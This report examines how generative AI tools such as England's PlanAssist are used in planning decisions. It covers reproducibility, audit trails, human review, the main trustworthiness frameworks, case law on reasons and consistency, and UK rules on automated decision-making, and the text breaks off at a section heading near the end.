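# Generative AI in Public Planning Decisions: Reproducibility, Audit Trails and Oversight

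## What does generative AI do in a planning office?

Planning permission is the consent a landowner needs before building, or before changing how land or a building is used. In England the local council usually grants or refuses it. Planning officers, who are public employees, do most of the work. They read each application, compare it with local and national policy, and then either decide it or advise elected councillors. Because much of the job is reading and writing, governments and software firms now want to give parts of it to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. In planning this mostly means large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and write their output one piece at a time.

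England's Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) is paying Google Cloud, Google DeepMind and the AI company Faculty to build PlanAssist, an assistant for planning officers that was called Augmented Planning Decisions until autumn 2026. Officers in Barnet, Camden and Dorset began testing it in May 2026. It starts with householder applications, which are requests for permission to alter or extend a single home. *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) puts the reduction in assessment time at up to 58%, but this figure comes from Google DeepMind, one of the tool's developers.

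### One extension, from receipt to appeal

A couple might want to build a single-storey extension at the back of their house. If it is slightly too deep for the national rules that let small works go ahead without an application, they have to apply to the council, so they fill in an online form, attach drawings and pay a fee.

The council first checks that the application is complete, which planners call validation. The eight weeks that the law allows for a householder decision start only once the application is valid. Applicants often leave things out. *Data-driven development management* (MHCLG Digital, 2026) reports that people enter the same information in different formats, and that officers have to chase some details because they are missing or hard to find. AI can read the form and drawings and list what is missing.

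The next stage is consultation, when the council tells the neighbours, asks specialist bodies where it needs to, and waits 21 days. Software cannot shorten that wait. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran the purchase of PlanAssist for the ministry, accepted this in its tender notice, *MHCLG Augmented Planning Decisions* (2025). The notice set a target of cutting processing from upwards of eight weeks to about four, but excluded consultation periods, site visits and outside experts' replies. This makes the target hard to interpret, since consultation alone takes three of the eight weeks. A model can summarise the comments at this stage, but there is little need for that when an application, such as one for a kitchen extension, draws only two letters.

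The officer then usually visits the site and sees how close the neighbour's window is and which way the garden slopes. A model can work from the officer's notes and photographs afterwards, but its output depends on what the officer noticed.

Back at the desk, the officer looks for the policies that apply. The officer must by law follow the council's adopted plan unless material considerations indicate otherwise. A material consideration is anything the law requires or allows a planning decision-maker to weigh, such as a neighbour's loss of light. The officer also checks for constraints: a conservation area, a protected tree, or an Article 4 direction, which removes some national rights to build without applying for planning permission. Many of these rules are spread across hundreds of pages of documents, as the government complained in its June 2026 press release *AI tool to slash planning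 decision times*. Finding the right ones looks like the task best suited to a language model with a search system.

A model can draft every part of the officer's report, which sets out the site, the proposal, the comments, the policies, an assessment and a recommendation.

Officers took 96% of planning decisions in England between January and March 2026, under powers that councils delegate to them, and committees of councillors took the rest, according to the ministry's statistical release *Planning applications in England* (2026). The government's chief planner, Averley (2026), told councils in *Update on Planning Committees, Biodiversity Net Gain and Planning Fees* that from 31 October 2026 officers must decide certain types of application in all circumstances. The ministry listed householder development, which includes house extensions, among those types in its evidence to UK Parliament's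 *Draft Town and Country Planning (Discharge of Local Planning Authority Functions) (England)* (2026), with separate treatment for applications in which the council, its members or its staff have an interest. From then, in nearly every householder case, whoever checks an AI draft before the decision takes effect will be an officer rather than a committee.

If the council refuses or takes too long, the couple can appeal to the Planning Inspectorate (2026), a national agency that took a median of 18 weeks over the planning cases it decided in June. The officer's report, including any wording a model supplied, goes into the appeal papers. DSIT also named the Inspectorate among the bodies that may use PlanAssist. If it does, the same software could help write a refusal and then help judge the appeal against it.

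### How a model drafts the report

A language model trained on many planning reports can imitate one, but its training doesn't give it reliable information about Barnet's current policy on rear extensions. Developers address this with retrieval, which fetches passages from a document store and gives them to the model to answer from.

Before any application arrives, software cuts the council's policies and guidance into passages of perhaps a few paragraphs each. A separate model turns every passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When the couple's application comes in, the software extracts the facts (address, depth, height, materials) and looks up the constraints on a digital map. It then turns a query, such as "depth of single-storey rear extensions", into the same kind of list and selects the passages whose lists are closest to it.

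Those passages go to the language model together with the facts of the application, the council's report template and an instruction to write. The model only calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, which is a word or part of one, given all the text so far. The software picks a piece according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model calculates again. Because each choice becomes part of the text the model continues from, a draft that has already stated that the extension "would harm" the neighbour's outlook will tend to go on to argue for harm.

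Some errors in this arrangement are much easier to catch than others. If the model misquotes a policy, an officer who opens the policy will see it. If the store still holds a plan that the council has replaced, quotations from it will match the source but be out of date. An error is hardest to catch when the search misses a relevant policy, perhaps because the policy uses the phrase "subordinate to the host dwelling" and the query used "depth". The draft will then read well and its citations will check out, but it will omit the policy that should have settled the case. Peixoto (2025), in *Why Generative AI Isn't Transforming Government (Yet)*, noted that systems with retrieval still cannot guarantee accuracy.

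### The uses, from the archive to the recommendation

The use furthest from the planning decision is digitising old records. In England, councils can do this with Extract, which the government opened to all of them in June 2026. It runs on Google DeepMind's Gemini model (*PM unveils AI breakthrough to slash planning delays*, 2025). An officer uploads a scanned document, such as a decades-old tree preservation order, and Extract turns its text, including handwritten notes, and its map features into data that a mapping system can use. Users check the result before they export it. They needed to make only minor edits in about two thirds of cases (MHCLG Digital, *Extract is here*, 2026), which suggests heavier correction in the others. Errors can still affect later decisions, because if a boundary is in the wrong place and nobody notices, every later check on the houses nearby will use an incorrect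 map.

Checking that an application is complete is a step closer to the decision. Leeds City Council has piloted Xylo Core, a tool from the company Xylo that helps officers validate applications, find the planning history and relevant policies, and draft sections of the report. MHCLG Digital's *The planning technology projects changing the planning system* (2026) described a three-month test on live applications in which officers reviewed and approved the drafts before using them. One product therefore covers several of the steps above, so a council that buys a tool to check completeness may also get one that drafts reports.

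Summarising public comments matters most when a council draws up a local plan and receives many responses. The planning service for Cambridge and South Cambridgeshire worked with the University of Liverpool on PlanAI, which condenses such responses. It handles comments on plans, and its published results do not cover objections to individual applications. Central government may do the same with responses to its own consultations. The housing ministry, MHCLG, warned respondents to *Proposed reforms to the National Planning Policy Framework* (2025), a consultation on national policy, that AI might process their answers. A summary is good for showing what most people think, but it is liable to drop a point made in a single letter. Under planning law, one neighbour's report of a covered well or a bat roost may matter more than two hundred complaints about the design.

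Environmental reviews describe how a project would affect things such as wildlife, water and traffic. House extensions seldom need one, but a review for a highway or power line may run to hundreds of pages. In the United States, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has built PermitAI for the Department of Energy to help federal staff prepare these reviews faster by drawing on a large collection of past ones. The model's text becomes part of the evidence, so a decision-maker can weigh that evidence carefully and still make the wrong decision if the review has left out a species.

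Most generative AI in government has so far assisted staff without recommending an outcome. In the public services that Peixoto reviewed in 2025, which were well outside planning, it usually summarised or drafted text for a person who then took over. French civil servants used an assistant called Albert to summarise documents and draft replies, which a human reviewed and sent. Brazil's Supreme Court used a tool called MARIA to summarise legal material for its clerks and find precedents.

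PlanAssist goes further. It sorts incoming applications, summarises them and gives the officer an initial assessment. For that assessment, DSIT asked for help with "planning balance evaluation" and "decision reasoning", and for reasoned recommendations. Seven months later, however, MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) said that the balancing of competing considerations "remains with the officer". Both can be true if the officer does the balancing again from the start. But reviewing a provisional answer, with reasons already supplied, is a different job from starting with the drawings.

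### Older tools under the same name

Much of what governments call AI is older technology. Peixoto found that inventories of AI in public services often list long-standing statistical techniques or rule-based decision trees. The distinction matters in planning because statistical techniques, rule-based systems and generative AI fail in different ways.

A rule-based checker applies conditions that a person wrote down. If the limit is four metres and the drawing shows 4.2, the program fails it every time, and anyone can read the rule. A statistical forecast uses past cases to estimate a number, such as the expected traffic at a junction or the chance that a council will approve a scheme. The same data and fitted model normally produce the same number, though the reasons behind it may be hard to explain. A language model writes reasons fluently, but the wording may change from one run to the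 next, and the reasons may not be what produced the recommendation.

Real products combine several techniques. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, California offered local officials a plan checker from the Australian firm Archistar that combines computer vision and machine learning with coded rules. Reported benefits can also be credited to the wrong tool. *Building better planning*, a web page by the UK government's AI team about Extract and PlanAssist, cited a 60% cut in invalid applications and a 45% cut in processing time. Those figures are for the digital planning software that can use Extract's data, but a quick reader could easily attribute them to Extract itself.

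The older approach of using ordinary software may well turn out to be better for validation. In November 2026 the ministry began consulting on a rule that would require applicants to submit all planning applications as structured data in a single format. Once they do, an ordinary program can check whether a field is empty. A language model would still be useful for checking the drawings.

### Four terms

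Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same inputs, where the result may be the wording, the recommendation or the reasons. Auditability is how well someone outside the process can check a decision from the council's records. Human review means that a person examines an AI output before it takes effect and has the power to reject it. Institutional oversight means that bodies with power over an agency, such as courts, appeal bodies, auditors and ombudsmen, check its work.

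A tool can have one of these properties and lack the others. A program that misreads a policy the same way every time is still reproducible. An officer may review a draft carefully but keep no record of the review, leaving an inspector on appeal with nothing to audit.

### How many applications, and how many are for extensions

Official sources give different figures for the number of planning applications in England each year. The June 2026 press release gave around 350,000, and in November MHCLG Digital gave more than 500,000. The official statistics are lower than both, showing that councils received 315,900 applications in the year to March 2026 and decided 298,100.

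The 350,000 is probably an older count, rounded. The official total fell by 5% over that year, so it was a little over 330,000 the year before. The 500,000 almost certainly includes more kinds of application, although MHCLG Digital gave no breakdown. Under *PS1 and PS2*, the ministry's guidance on filing returns, councils leave several common types out of the main total, including requests to sign off conditions on an earlier permission, applications for work on protected trees, certificates that a building is lawful, and "prior approvals", a lighter check on works that national rules already permit. There are only about 5,200 prior approvals a quarter, so the other types would have to make up most of the 184,000 difference, which is plausible. For planning permission in the ordinary sense, 315,900 is the figure to use.

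The differing figures for householder applications have a simpler explanation, which is that somebody misread a category. DSIT's tender notice gave 69% as the share of applications in the "other" class, which includes householder development, advertisements, changes of use, listed building consents and some demolition. The June 2026 press release gave "nearly 70%" for householder applications alone, and *Building better planning* made the same mistake with 69%. MHCLG Digital said that householder and similar applications make up around 70% of an officer's workload. That is a claim about hours, which a share of cases cannot support because extensions are among the quickest cases to deal with.

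Councils made 151,900 householder decisions in the year to March 2026, or 51% of all planning decisions, according to official figures. A tool that handled only householder applications would therefore cover some 50,000 fewer decisions a year than the publicity implies. Councils granted 90% of these applications, which makes a tool's recommendations harder to test, because a program that recommended approval every time would agree with the council in nine cases out of ten.

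## What would make such a tool trustworthy?

The program that approves every house extension agrees with the council nine times out of ten. Officers would probably like it because it would save them time, and those who judged it by their everyday experience would come to trust it. That trust would be misplaced, because in the tenth case its draft would support an extension that should be refused.

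### Being trusted and deserving trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that public bodies should aim for well-grounded trust rather than simply more trust, because people sometimes trust frauds and distrust honest officials. For her, good grounds are evidence that someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. Trust is an attitude that a survey can measure, but trustworthiness depends on how a tool performs and how the people behind it behave, both of which users may find hard to observe. Trustworthiness also varies by task. The same assistant might deserve an officer's trust when it looks up tree preservation orders, but not when it judges whether a dormer window spoils a street.

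Much of what the public hears about planning tools influences trust in them without showing whether they are trustworthy. In *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, Naisha Polaine, Barnet Council's executive director for growth, praised the PlanAssist prototype for its potential to save officers' time. Her praise carries some weight because Barnet is testing the tool, but a tool can save time and still get some cases wrong.

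Widespread use of AI among architects does not mean that they think it improves their work. CIC's *AI adoption reaches tipping point across UK architecture* (2026) reports that 74% of practices used AI in the Royal Institute of British Architects' survey of its members, up from 59% a year earlier. According to Workplace Insight's *UK architects arrive at AI ‘tipping point’*, three quarters of respondents reported higher productivity, but most did not think that AI improved the quality of their work.

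Better evidence is scarce outside planning too. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* cites the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which found "a surprising lack of evidence on the effectiveness and impact of AI tools", even on narrow technical questions. The institute concluded that governments have to test a tool in the setting where staff will use it and compare it with the existing method.

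### What the main frameworks ask for

Several international and national bodies have tried to define "trustworthy AI". The OECD adopted AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. For governments, it now groups the necessary measures into enablers (such as data, skills and procurement), guardrails (such as rules, transparency and oversight) and engagement with the public and staff. On this approach, trustworthiness depends partly on the agency using the tool. A council with a disorganised policy archive and untrained officers could not use even a very good assistant safely. The OECD also wants agencies to ask whether AI is the right answer to their problem.

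An expert group advising the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. The group said that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and should meet seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental wellbeing; and accountability.

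The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes an approach closer to engineering. It lists characteristics of trustworthy AI, with "valid and reliable" as the base for the others. It then sets out four tasks for organisations: to govern, map, measure and manage their risks. All of these documents are voluntary, although later laws and policies have drawn on them.

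| | OECD | EU expert group | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system should function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions | The system should work across a range of inputs and behave the same way when someone repeats a test under the same conditions | Developers should report accuracy together with a realistic test set and the test method |
| Transparency | People affected should get plain information about the data and logic behind an output, where feasible | Developers should document data and processes so that others can trace a result, and should tell people when they are dealing with AI | People who deal with the system should have information about it and its outputs, suited to their role |
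| Human agency | Safeguards should include human oversight and a way to override the system | A person may intervene in each decision, monitor the system as it runs, or control whether and when to use it | The organisation should define, assess and document its own oversight process |
| Accountability | Each party should answer for the system according to its role and keep data, processes and decisions traceable | Auditors should be able to assess the system, and people it harms should have redress | The organisation should assign responsibilities; accountability presupposes transparency |

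The documents agree on most points, and NIST's is the most specific about testing. It is unclear how much any of them would help a council decide whether to rely on an AI assistant for rear extension applications.

Suppose the developer runs the assistant on 200 old householder applications, of which the council granted 180 and refused 20, and the assistant matches the council's decision in 184. Two assistants with this 92% match rate could make very different mistakes. One might recommend approving all 180 granted schemes but catch only four of the 20 refusals, so it would support most of the harmful extensions. Another might catch 16 of the refusals but wrongly oppose 12 acceptable extensions, which would frustrate those households and give officers some extra work.

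The OECD's test is whether the system functions "appropriately", which a supplier could claim for either version. The EU group would add a repeat run, but does not settle whether the second run must produce the same words or only the same recommendation. NIST's approach has the advantage that the developer would have to describe the 200 cases and the method, which should reveal the 20 refusals. But NIST deliberately leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance, so the council would still have to decide how many missed refusals are too many.

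The other rows of the table leave similar gaps. A council could argue that it meets the call for transparency with a single line in the report saying that it used AI. That line would not help the couple or their neighbour if the search missed the policy that should have decided the case, but they could discover the omission from a list of the passages the software retrieved and those it ranked just below. On human agency, an officer who skims the draft for forty seconds and one who reopens every drawing both count as overseeing the system, unless the council has defined oversight more tightly. Everyone agrees that somebody must answer for the missed policy, but the frameworks do not divide the blame between the council that adopted the policy, the team that loaded it and the company that built the search.

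The frameworks don't specify acceptable error rates because they have to cover systems as different as medical scanners and tax chatbots, and no single rate would suit all of them. The agency or its supplier therefore has to set the rates.

### What planning scholars add

Planning scholars came to the subject late. In their review essay, *The Ethical Concerns of Artificial Intelligence in Urban Planning*, Sanchez, Brenman and Ye (2024) searched three academic databases for work on planning, AI and ethics and found six publications. They group the concerns into bias, privacy, equity and inclusivity, accountability and transparency, and misinformation and disinformation.

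Some of these concerns, such as bias, matter more for citywide analysis than for a kitchen extension. If a city has historically invested more in its wealthier districts, a model that learns from that record may recommend more of the same. Disinformation is a direct concern in casework. Sanchez and colleagues describe a developer who manipulates data to make a site look more suitable than it is. This would be easy to do with a language model, because the applicant writes much of the model's input.

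On accountability, they imagine an AI system that recommends cutting public transport in an area, leaving poorer residents with worse access. They ask whether the developers, the data providers, the planners or the political leadership would be to blame, and do not claim to have the answer. They also warn that the usual remedy, a "human in the loop", may assume more expertise, consistency and dependability than people can reasonably supply. They recommend audits and ethics committees, among other measures, but concede that such committees do not always use their role well and that much depends on whether anyone acts on the findings.

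The essay also defends AI by arguing that human planners have biases that are hard to detect, misremember their reasons and make things up. It calls the brain the ultimate black box. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares AI with an ideal officer, but a weaker argument for worrying less about AI. An inspector can question an officer, and the officer's professional body can discipline misconduct. A blind spot in a shared model would also affect every council that used it, rather than one officer's caseload.

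Ache (2025) is more critical, arguing in *Artificial intelligence and the planning task* that AI tends to reinforce existing norms and is bound up with corporate power. The danger in householder casework is that an assistant drafting from past reports would favour the kind of extension the council has always allowed. Some residents would welcome that, and councils value consistency, but it could disadvantage a good design that is unusual.

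### Where the officer's discretion goes

Discretion is an official's freedom to choose between lawful courses of action. A planning officer might use it to accept a slightly overlong extension because the neighbour's garden is higher. Since the 1990s scholars have argued over whether computers reduce this freedom by automating the work or enlarge it by giving officials better information.

Goldsmith and Yang (2026), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that AI moves discretion between levels of the institution, between professional roles, and between officials and citizens, so it may shrink in one place and grow in another. Traditionally, the more discretion officials have, the more their decisions vary and the harder those decisions are to audit, because auditors rely on standard procedures. AI complicates this trade-off because it can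 take over routine steps, leaving officials more time for hard cases, and can also give managers a closer view of what their staff do.

The paper is conceptual and uses its cases as illustrations, so it does not measure how much discretion moves in any planning office. But its argument fits a tool like PlanAssist well. Someone has to choose which documents go into the policy store, how many passages the search returns, and how to instruct the model on weighing harm against benefit. Officers working without the tool make such choices case by case, often without noticing, whereas a product team makes many of them once for every council that uses the software. The officer still signs the decision and has the same legal power, but chooses from material that somebody else has selected.

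An overseer who checks only the officer's conduct would therefore miss part of the decision. The settings and the people allowed to change them need checking too. Records can also hide the shift. Goldsmith and Yang cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar of subsidy allocation in the Netherlands, where the computer system recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion they had exercised. A planning log that recorded only "officer accepted draft" would omit the same information.

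Goldsmith and Yang aim for "accountable discretion", meaning that officials keep room for judgement but remain answerable for how they use it. They propose equal access to AI, adaptable administrative structures, sound data governance, human-led decisions, and oversight that involves citizens. They attach actions to each proposal, which many similar lists don't, but a council would still need a way to check that people were leading the decisions.

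### What planners report

Research on planners' own experience is growing, mostly from small samples. Potts and Webb's *Scoping the potential for digital planning to ease resource pressures* surveyed 57 planning professionals in Wales in March and April 2025. About half worked for local planning authorities or national parks and a third for consultancies, and 61% had more than 15 years' experience. When asked what they used AI or machine learning for, 24% named processing and analysing information and 16%, only about nine people, named help with decisions. This was a year before officers began testing PlanAssist in England.

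Their reported skills are more worrying. In the same survey, 38% said they had no skill with AI, another 18% said their skill was limited, and only one in five rated themselves moderately or highly skilled. Respondents assessed themselves and were recruited through a professional newsletter or a social media post, so the figures could be too high or too low. If they are roughly right, many of the people expected to provide human oversight under the frameworks do not think they understand the tool.

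Finnish planners had even less experience. *Uses, opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in participatory urban planning* (Raymond, Nummi and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 34 planners, conducted in April and May 2024, and a focus group in which 13 of them later discussed the results. The researchers had approached 53 municipalities and reached 16. Of the respondents, 78% had never used AI in participatory planning, which involves consulting residents. Planners used generative AI mainly for creative work such as images and simulations, and saw potential in drafting plans and summarising expert reports. They feared data protection breaches, incorrect content and handing decisions over to software. Because so few had used the tools for participatory planning, the study is better evidence of what planners expect than of what happens in practice. The fieldwork is also more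 than two years old.

Lauren Andres and Mike Raco of University College London have looked at practice more directly, in two studies with more than sixty interviews with planners and other built-environment professionals in England, plus a comparison with Beijing. The Academy of Urbanism's *The Urbanism Hour* (2026), the announcement of a talk on this work, describes a considerable gap between the hopes for AI and what happens in practice. Two of its themes are that AI can create new burdens instead of removing existing ones and that legal, financial and professional conditions limit what is feasible. It gives no figures for any of this. Andres and Raco end by asking whether AI should adapt to planning or whether planning is already changing to suit AI. England's proposal to make applicants submit structured data could be an example of planning changing to suit AI, although ordinary software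 would benefit from it as much as AI would.

Larger surveys report more AI use. CIJ Europe's *AI now integral to city and infrastructure design, global survey finds* (2025) reported that 36% of engineers, architects and city planners used AI every day. Messe Frankfurt's *Artificial intelligence in planning and construction* noted that the engineering firm Arup commissioned the survey, which covered 5,000 professionals in ten countries. The survey counted large simulations and evolutionary algorithms as AI and grouped planners with two more technical professions, so it is weak evidence of AI use among officers who handle householder applications.

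Much AI use is informal. BEFA's *Mapping the AI Landscape in the Built Environment* (2026), a British study of professions from design to asset management, found that people often adopt AI before their organisations have the governance, assurance and skills to make it safe. The Royal Town Planning Institute's advice note of March 2025 describes the tools but leaves members to decide "how, when, and whether" to use them, according to Specification Online's *RTPI releases best practice advice for planners working with AI* (2025).

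These studies record what planners do, hope and fear, but surveys and interviews of this kind cannot show whether planners' trust is justified. Researchers would have to compare an officer's confidence in a set of drafts with the number of errors in them.

### Can anyone test a principle?

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger helped write the European guidelines as a member of the expert group, then became one of their sharpest critics. He had worked on "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, but the published text softened them. In a 2019 newspaper article he called the result "ethics washing" and described trustworthy AI as a marketing story, because he thought only people can be trustworthy. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that medicine can work from broad principles because doctors have shared aims, duties to patients,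 tested methods and real professional sanctions, which AI developers mostly lack.

The charge that such claims are public relations has some force in planning. A supplier can easily describe its product as transparent and human-centred, and no observation could prove the description wrong. Buyers are also short of independent advice. Vendors are bringing products to market faster than the profession can fully evaluate them, according to the American Planning Association's *AI and the Future of Urban Planning*, a call for research papers.

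A principle becomes testable once somebody writes it into a contract, a log or a measurement, because a supplier can then fail to meet it. For reliability, a council could require the supplier to find the deciding policy in at least 95 of 100 old refusals that the council picks and the supplier has never seen. For fairness, it could borrow the idea of counterfactual fairness, which Sanchez and colleagues describe, and check whether changing only the applicant's name changes the recommendation. For transparency, it could require the software to save every passage it retrieves.

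After promising results from Greater Cambridge's tool for summarising consultation comments, the ministry's digital team paid a further £45,000 to try it in five more authorities that differed in size, location and consultation platform. The team wanted to know whether the tool's speed, accuracy and quality would hold up elsewhere (MHCLG Digital, *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans*, 2026). Many buyers never check this, although the trial cost little. In the United States, the American Planning Association complains of "pilot paralysis", in which agencies run many small experiments but lack the money to expand them.

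*Symbiotic Planning Theory* (2026) goes further and proposes model cards (short statements of what a model is for and how it performed in tests), audit trails, public dashboards, a complaints process and performance figures broken down by social group. The agency would have to reauthorise the tool periodically, and renewal would depend on results for disadvantaged groups as well as compliance with the rules.

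The case behind that last condition involves electric scooters. Gainesville, Florida, requires scooter companies to place at least 10% of their fleet in designated Equity Zones. According to the University of Florida, the paper examined the gap between following this rule and achieving fairer outcomes. A company can comply by placing scooters in the zones even if residents get little use from them. The same could happen with an AI planning assistant. If a contract required an officer to open every draft, the log could show 100% compliance while officers read almost nothing. A testable term is only as useful as its link to the outcome people care about, so somebody has to check that link from time to time. According to the paper, the scheme still needs testing in fields such as housing.

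Contract terms also do not cover tools that staff use outside the contract. New South Wales, in Australia, has gone further than most governments in turning an ethics policy into procedure. Its AI Assurance Framework requires agencies to review their projects against the policy's principles. But according to *Mapping AI's role in NSW governance* (2025), a study from the University of Technology Sydney, the framework exempts commercial AI tools that an agency has not customised. That exemption covers an ordinary chatbot into which an officer pastes a neighbour's objection. The study also reports that many of the government workers whom the researcher contacted either did not know of the framework or felt uncomfortable discussing it.

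## What do laws and government policies require?

The main duties in planning law predate language models, and they apply in full whether an officer writes a report unaided or starts from an AI-generated draft. Rules written for AI or automated decisions can also apply, but several of them no longer do once a person takes the final decision.

### Who decides, and on what

In England, Parliament gave councils the power to grant planning permission. The Local Government Act 1972 lets a council delegate its functions to a committee, an officer or another council, but not to software. In *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, the law firm Shoosmiths expects the common-law duty not to delegate statutory powers to bear directly on human review. An officer may rely on a model's draft, as officers have long relied on consultants' reports, but must still reach their own view.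 If the officer signs whatever the software produces, an objector could argue that nobody with the legal power made the decision. This would be difficult to prove, because the signature looks the same whether or not the officer reached their own view.

The officer must also take account of every material consideration that the law requires. The courts rule on what counts as material, but the decision-maker chooses how much weight to give it, as the House of Lords held in *Tesco Stores v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1995). If an AI draft leaves out the neighbour's loss of light and the officer doesn't notice, the decision may be unlawful. But judges seldom interfere with planning judgement, so the decision is much harder to challenge if the draft mentions the light and gives it "limited weight", even though the model may have produced that phrase only because it is common in old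 reports.

The Equality Act 2010 also requires councils to consider how their decisions affect people with protected characteristics such as disability or race, and a council cannot hand that duty to a supplier. Shoosmiths cites *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), a facial recognition case in which the manufacturer refused, for commercial reasons, to disclose details needed to test the software for bias. The Court of Appeal thought the refusal understandable but held that it left the police unable to meet their duty. A council would have a similar problem if a supplier did not let it test a planning model.

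### Like cases and adequate reasons

The leading judgment on consistency is the Court of Appeal's *North Wiltshire District Council v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1992). In 1982, a planning inspector had decided that a site lay outside a village's limits and should not have a house on it. When a second application for the site reached appeal several years later, the council pointed to the earlier decision, but the new inspector's reasons did not deal with it. Lord Justice Mann held that an earlier appeal decision can be a material consideration, because similar cases should normally have similar outcomes. The later decision-maker may disagree with the earlier decision but must give reasons (Martin, 2013, *The decision in an earlier planning appeal*). If the reasons do not address such a disagreement, there will usually be substantial doubt about whether the later decision was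 lawful, according to the case report in Estates Gazette.

The principle extends to small domestic works. In *Butterworth v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government* (2015), Mr Justice Lindblom considered whether an inspector had neglected it in refusing a mansard roof extension to a London flat. The principle also applies to councils. In *Planning Permission*, Truman describes a case in which the High Court quashed a permission because the council had made inconsistent decisions without adequately explaining them.

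An assistant whose document store holds only policies could easily break this rule. It would not find last year's refusal of the same extension three doors away, so its draft would not explain why the new case is different. Adding old decisions to the store would help, but a search by similarity of meaning may return reports written from the same template instead of cases that raise the same planning issue. The draft also cannot cite only the decisions that support its conclusion. In the Queen's Bench Division's *Gladman Developments Ltd v SSHCLG* (2019), earlier inspectors had disagreed on a question about one local policy. The court held that the latest inspector still had to address their decisions, and quashed the new decision.

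This duty is different from reproducibility. A model that gives every applicant the same answer may still depart from what the council's officers decided before they had the model, and the council would have to explain the departure.

A council's duty to give reasons for a planning decision depends partly on the outcome. Regulations require it to state its full reasons when it refuses permission. It has no general common law duty to give reasons when it grants permission, though fairness may sometimes require them, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Supreme Court Decision*. But when an officer uses delegated power to grant a permission, the Openness of Local Government Bodies Regulations 2014 require a written record, with the reasons and any alternatives the officer considered and rejected. Officers now take nearly all householder decisions, so most approvals of house extensions need recorded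 reasons.

Lord Brown set the standard for those reasons in *South Buckinghamshire District Council v Porter (No 2)* (2004). They can be brief, but they must be intelligible and show how the decision-maker resolved the main disputed issues. Landmark Chambers' *Supreme Court on the duty to give reasons in planning cases* notes that the Supreme Court confirmed in 2017 that this standard applies to councils as well as to inspectors. The 2017 case concerned a large housing scheme in a protected landscape near Dover. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* reports the court's holding that the explanation must leave "no room for genuine doubt" about what the council decided and why.

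A language model can easily write reasons that meet this standard on paper, but they may not be the officer's reasons. If the officer changes a draft's recommendation from approval to refusal but leaves in two paragraphs saying that the effect on the neighbour is acceptable, the report will contradict itself and the council may lose in court. If the officer agrees with the recommendation for a different reason and doesn't rewrite the draft, the report will read well and nobody outside the council will know that the reasons aren't the officer's.

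### Automated decisions and personal data in the UK

Britain has no general AI statute, so the main rules on automated decisions are in data protection law. The old Article 22 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) allowed a solely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects on a person only if a contract required it, the law authorised it or the person consented. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make such decisions more freely, provided they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.

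Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as data about health or ethnic origin. A planning application can easily contain such information, for example when a couple explains that they need an extension because a parent who uses a wheelchair is moving in.

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, says in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), that for involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should be able to influence the outcome, have the authority to change it, understand the system's limits and take account of the information behind the decision. The review must happen while the decision can still be changed. The ICO wants this review for every decision, not just a sample, and advises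 organisations to record how the person was involved.

The draft standard for meaningful involvement requires much more than a signature, but it is not yet final. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May. Regulations also require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. In *Automated decision-making* (2026), the law firm Burges Salmon expected the code before the end of the year. The Act also lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, which could override both the draft and the code.

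It is unclear how well the rules fit planning. The ICO's draft treats the refusal of a permit as a legal effect, which seems to cover planning permission. But the draft also requires a decision to be about a person and to evaluate personal information, whereas a decision on an extension mostly evaluates the proposed structure. The address and drawings may well count as personal data about the owner. It is less clear whether assessing the structure also evaluates the owner, and a council would be unwise to assume that it doesn't. The rules don't protect applicants that are companies.

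The 2025 Act removes a data protection obstacle to automated decisions but does not change planning law, so it does not entitle a council to let software decide planning applications. Shoosmiths points out that public bodies used to have an incentive to involve a person, because doing so kept them outside Article 22, and that the reform weakens this incentive. In planning, the duty not to delegate still gives councils a reason to involve a person.

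The right of access lets people ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data, usually within a month. If a decision was solely automated, they can also get meaningful information about the logic involved. In a February 2025 ruling on credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice said this means explaining "the procedure and principles actually applied". British courts can take that ruling into account but do not have to follow it. Where an officer was meaningfully involved, the couple can still ask for their own data in the model's input and draft, but this right does not entitle them to an explanation of the logic. It also covers personal data, not whole documents, so the draft's comments on the neighbour's outlook may fall outside it.

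Anyone can ask for planning documents under the Environmental Information Regulations 2004. A council might try to withhold an AI draft under the regulations' exception for unfinished documents, but it would then have to show that the public interest favoured withholding it.

Data protection law also lets people object when a public body processes their personal data to carry out a public task. The body must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds to continue. Shoosmiths argues that dealing with an objection requires a human to review the practice, even where the rules on automated decisions do not apply. This may be a planning applicant's most useful right against a tool that only assists, but the review may cover the council's general use of the tool rather than the draft in that applicant's case.

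### Britain's public register

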